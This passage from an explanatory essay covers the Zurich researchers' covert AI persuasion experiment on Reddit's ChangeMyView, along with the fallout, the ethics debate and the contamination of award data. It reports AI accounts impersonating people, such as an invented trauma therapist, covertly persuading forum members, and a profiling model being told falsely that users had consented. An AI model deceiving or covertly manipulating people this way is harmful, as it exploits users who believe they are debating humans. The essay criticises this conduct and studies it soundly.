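The moderators answered that they would have refused permission if asked. They described the forum as "a decidedly human space" and wrote that people don't go there to discuss their views with AI or to serve as experimental subjects. They objected especially to the profiling of posters. In the prompt that 404 Media published in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

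The moderators also said that the ethics committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting the committee again.

One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to give researchers data and help, especially when they asked first. But the moderators wouldn't accept researchers manipulating members instead of observing them. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to advise against publication, review how it had approved the study, apologize publicly, strengthen its oversight, and require researchers to get permission from moderators in future. They argued that publishing the results would encourage other researchers to run similar experiments.

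After more than a month of discussions with the researchers and the university, the moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said that Reddit had banned the accounts and was sending formal legal demands to the university and the researchers, but didn't say what the demands were.

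### The warning and the unpublished study

In the university's first response, its ethics commission told the moderators that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But it said that the project yielded important insights, that risks such as trauma were minimal, and that suppressing the study would be disproportionate. It also said it had no legal power to prevent publication.

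By 29 April, the researchers had decided not to publish. The university said they had made that decision themselves. It also said it would investigate further, and that its ethics committee would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

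The university has never named the researchers. According to The Atlantic, one of them wrote to Giovanni Spitale, another scholar at the university, that the team was receiving "dozens of death threats".

As of late 2026, neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced an outcome of the legal demands or the further investigation. The decision not to publish gave the moderators what they had asked for, but outsiders are unlikely ever to see which comments belonged to which condition or what happened in the deleted threads, so the team's claims about AI persuasion will probably remain unchecked.

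### Did the experiment need deception?

Many independent researchers condemned the experiment, but not all of them rejected deception in principle. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can sometimes justify it. Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals also thought deception could be acceptable but doubted it was reasonable here, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*.

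In an interview with Horizons, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said researchers may study people without their consent only if the risk is no greater than that of everyday life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. Afterwards, they must tell participants about the study as soon as possible, explain why they weren't asked, and let them withdraw their data. She added that researchers who work in a community also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, as they would in a school.

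The experiment clearly failed the last condition. Hurst thought the invented trauma therapist probably also made it more than low-risk, although she admitted she might not have foreseen such personas if she had reviewed the plan. The researchers asked the moderators to let them inform the community, but no report mentions an offer to let individual posters withdraw their data.

The moderators pointed to OpenAI's test as an alternative to the experiment. That test used archived posts and deceived nobody on the forum, but it relied on outside raters, so it couldn't answer the researchers' question.

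Experiments with volunteers are a better reply. In the experiments described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's advantage over expert humans likely came from its speed and longer messages, since coached experts could match an AI restricted to human speed and human-length messages. A covert forum experiment that compared only award rates couldn't have shown this.

But those volunteers knew they were in a study. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much that sort of setting matters by randomly assigning 3,160 participants to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

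| Kind of persuasion | Change in attitude | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect. This supports the Zurich team's point that experiments with overt persuasion can give a misleading picture of what AI does in ordinary use. It also weakens their claim that deceiving an existing community was the only alternative, because Kalla studied hidden persuasion among participants assigned to a chatbot he had built.

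The two settings still differ because Kalla's participants were using a chatbot and may not have wanted to discuss the policy at all, whereas people on ChangeMyView request opposing arguments and believe that other people write them. To study that situation with consent, researchers could run a temporary debate forum for volunteers who know that some members may be AI but agree not to learn which ones until the end. The volunteers would be warier than real ChangeMyView users were in 2024, so the results would be less representative of the subreddit. The moderators were still entitled to decide that their members shouldn't be experimented on without consent to avoid that limitation.

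In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research said the experiment harmed the marginalized groups whose members the AI impersonated, the forum, and other scientists, who depend on public trust, as well as the posters. It warned that companies use scandals like this one as a reason to restrict independent research while continuing to experiment on their own users.

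### Who writes the comments and who gives the deltas

Researchers who collect ChangeMyView threads from late 2024 and early 2025 can remove comments by the known Zurich accounts. They should probably drop the affected threads entirely, because an AI comment may have won a delta that would otherwise have gone to a person, or changed what other people wrote. They can do either only because the Zurich team came forward, and others who post AI comments have no reason to identify themselves.

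Detection won't solve the problem. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure and had since improved its tools. But 13 accounts were still active when the moderators published their list, about a month after they first heard from the researchers. The Atlantic notes that the Zurich comparison assumes no other user was getting help from AI, so the award rates the abstract gives for people may be based partly on AI-written comments.

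A small number of AI comments can have a large effect on the awards. If a share *s* of comments come from AI, and an AI comment is *k* times as likely as a human one to win,

AI share of awarded comments = sk ÷ (sk + 1 − s)

If AI wrote 5% of root-level comments and won awards 5.4 times as often as humans, the ratio of the overall Zurich rate to the human rate, it would have written 22% of the awarded comments. At 2.4 times, the worst-case ratio for the Zurich accounts, the share would still be 11%. A developer who trained a model on recent winners could be training it partly on another model's output, including made-up personal experiences.

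People may also change how they award deltas to one another. Retraction Watch quotes Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A poster who now suspects every personal story may give fewer deltas for true ones. Researchers could look for this by comparing how often personal stories won deltas before and after 26 April 2025, though other changes on the forum could also cause a drop.

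This is a good reason to keep using the threads from before 2016, despite their age, as Dönmez and Falenska did. Anyone who needs newer data would have to recruit argument writers and judges whose identities they can verify.

Researchers need to verify that the judges are human, because AI can also write original posts and award deltas. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Zurich experiment. But language models agree with one another about which replies are persuasive more than they agree with people, so automated posters would tend to reward the replies that models favor. DeltaBot would include those awards in its totals even though no person had changed their mind.
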